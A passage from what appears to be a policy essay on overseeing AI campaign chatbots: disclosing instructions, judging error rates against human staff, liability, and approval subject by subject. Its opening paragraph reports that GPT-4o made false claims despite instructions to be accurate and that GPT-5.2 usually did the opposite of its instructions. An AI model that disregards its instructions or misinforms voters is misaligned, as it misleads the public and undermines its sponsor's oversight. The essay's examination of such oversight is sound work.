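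The comparison with a human canvasser is weakest on obedience. A campaign that tells a canvasser never to accuse anybody of a crime can expect the canvasser to comply, or at least to object. An instruction to a model only makes compliance likely. GPT-4o still made false claims when told to use accurate arguments, and GPT-5.2 usually did the opposite of what its instructions asked. An instruction set can therefore be a poor guide to what the bot told voters, even if it accurately records what the sponsor wanted. An authority that asks for the instructions should also ask for the test results, the findings from the samples and a dated list of changes.

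In some systems the instructions are nearly the whole product. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* describes a tool for informing voters that relies on explicit constraints in the prompt rather than a specially trained model. If a sponsor published a prompt like that, researchers and rivals could run it and look for faults. Few campaigns would volunteer, because publishing it would also reveal their strategy, so it is more realistic to require disclosure to the authority alone.

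### An average and a sentence

The main objection to this approach is that approving a system certifies its average performance. A reviewer can sign a statement that fewer than 1% of replies are false, but the opponent's complaint is about one reply, and a low error rate doesn't repair the damage to the opponent's reputation. By contrast, someone who pre-approves an advertisement has read the exact words that caused the harm.

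Supervisors of human staff don't approve every sentence either. A brokerage firm supervises its brokers' letters to individual clients through training and spot checks, and a shop manager doesn't listen to every conversation at the till. Organisations can also tolerate very low accuracy from people. When Canada's auditors placed 167 test calls to the tax agency in early 2025, staff answered questions about individual tax accurately 17% of the time, according to Wealth Professional's *Tax filing preparation body slams CRA following scathing auditor general report*. For business tax and benefits the figure was 54%, according to CJME (2025). A chatbot that is right 90% of the time would be much more accurate.

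People can also be much better than a bot, so whether a bot's average accuracy is good enough depends on whom it replaces. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for providing sexual health information* tested three chatbots on 195 real questions from clients. Nurses had answered 98.5% of them correctly, while the chatbots answered between 64.8% and 85.2% correctly. Replacing those nurses with the best chatbot would have made a clinic's error rate about ten times as high.

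The comparison with staff is a good argument for letting sponsors run bots without anyone reading every line, but a weaker one for excusing them when a line is false. An employer is vicariously liable for an employee's individual wrong, however good the training, and a sponsor that relies on the comparison should accept that too. Good supervision would then help the sponsor where liability depends on care, as in negligence, but the sponsor would still be liable wherever it would have been for the same words from a human employee.

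An average error rate can also hide errors concentrated in one subject. If all 200 of the campaign's replies about voting were wrong and every other message was right, the rate would be only 0.2%. It makes more sense to approve the bot subject by subject. The campaign could allow only answers from the library on voting, refunds and accusations against named people, and let the model write its own answers about the candidate's farm policy, with a filter and a weekly sample.
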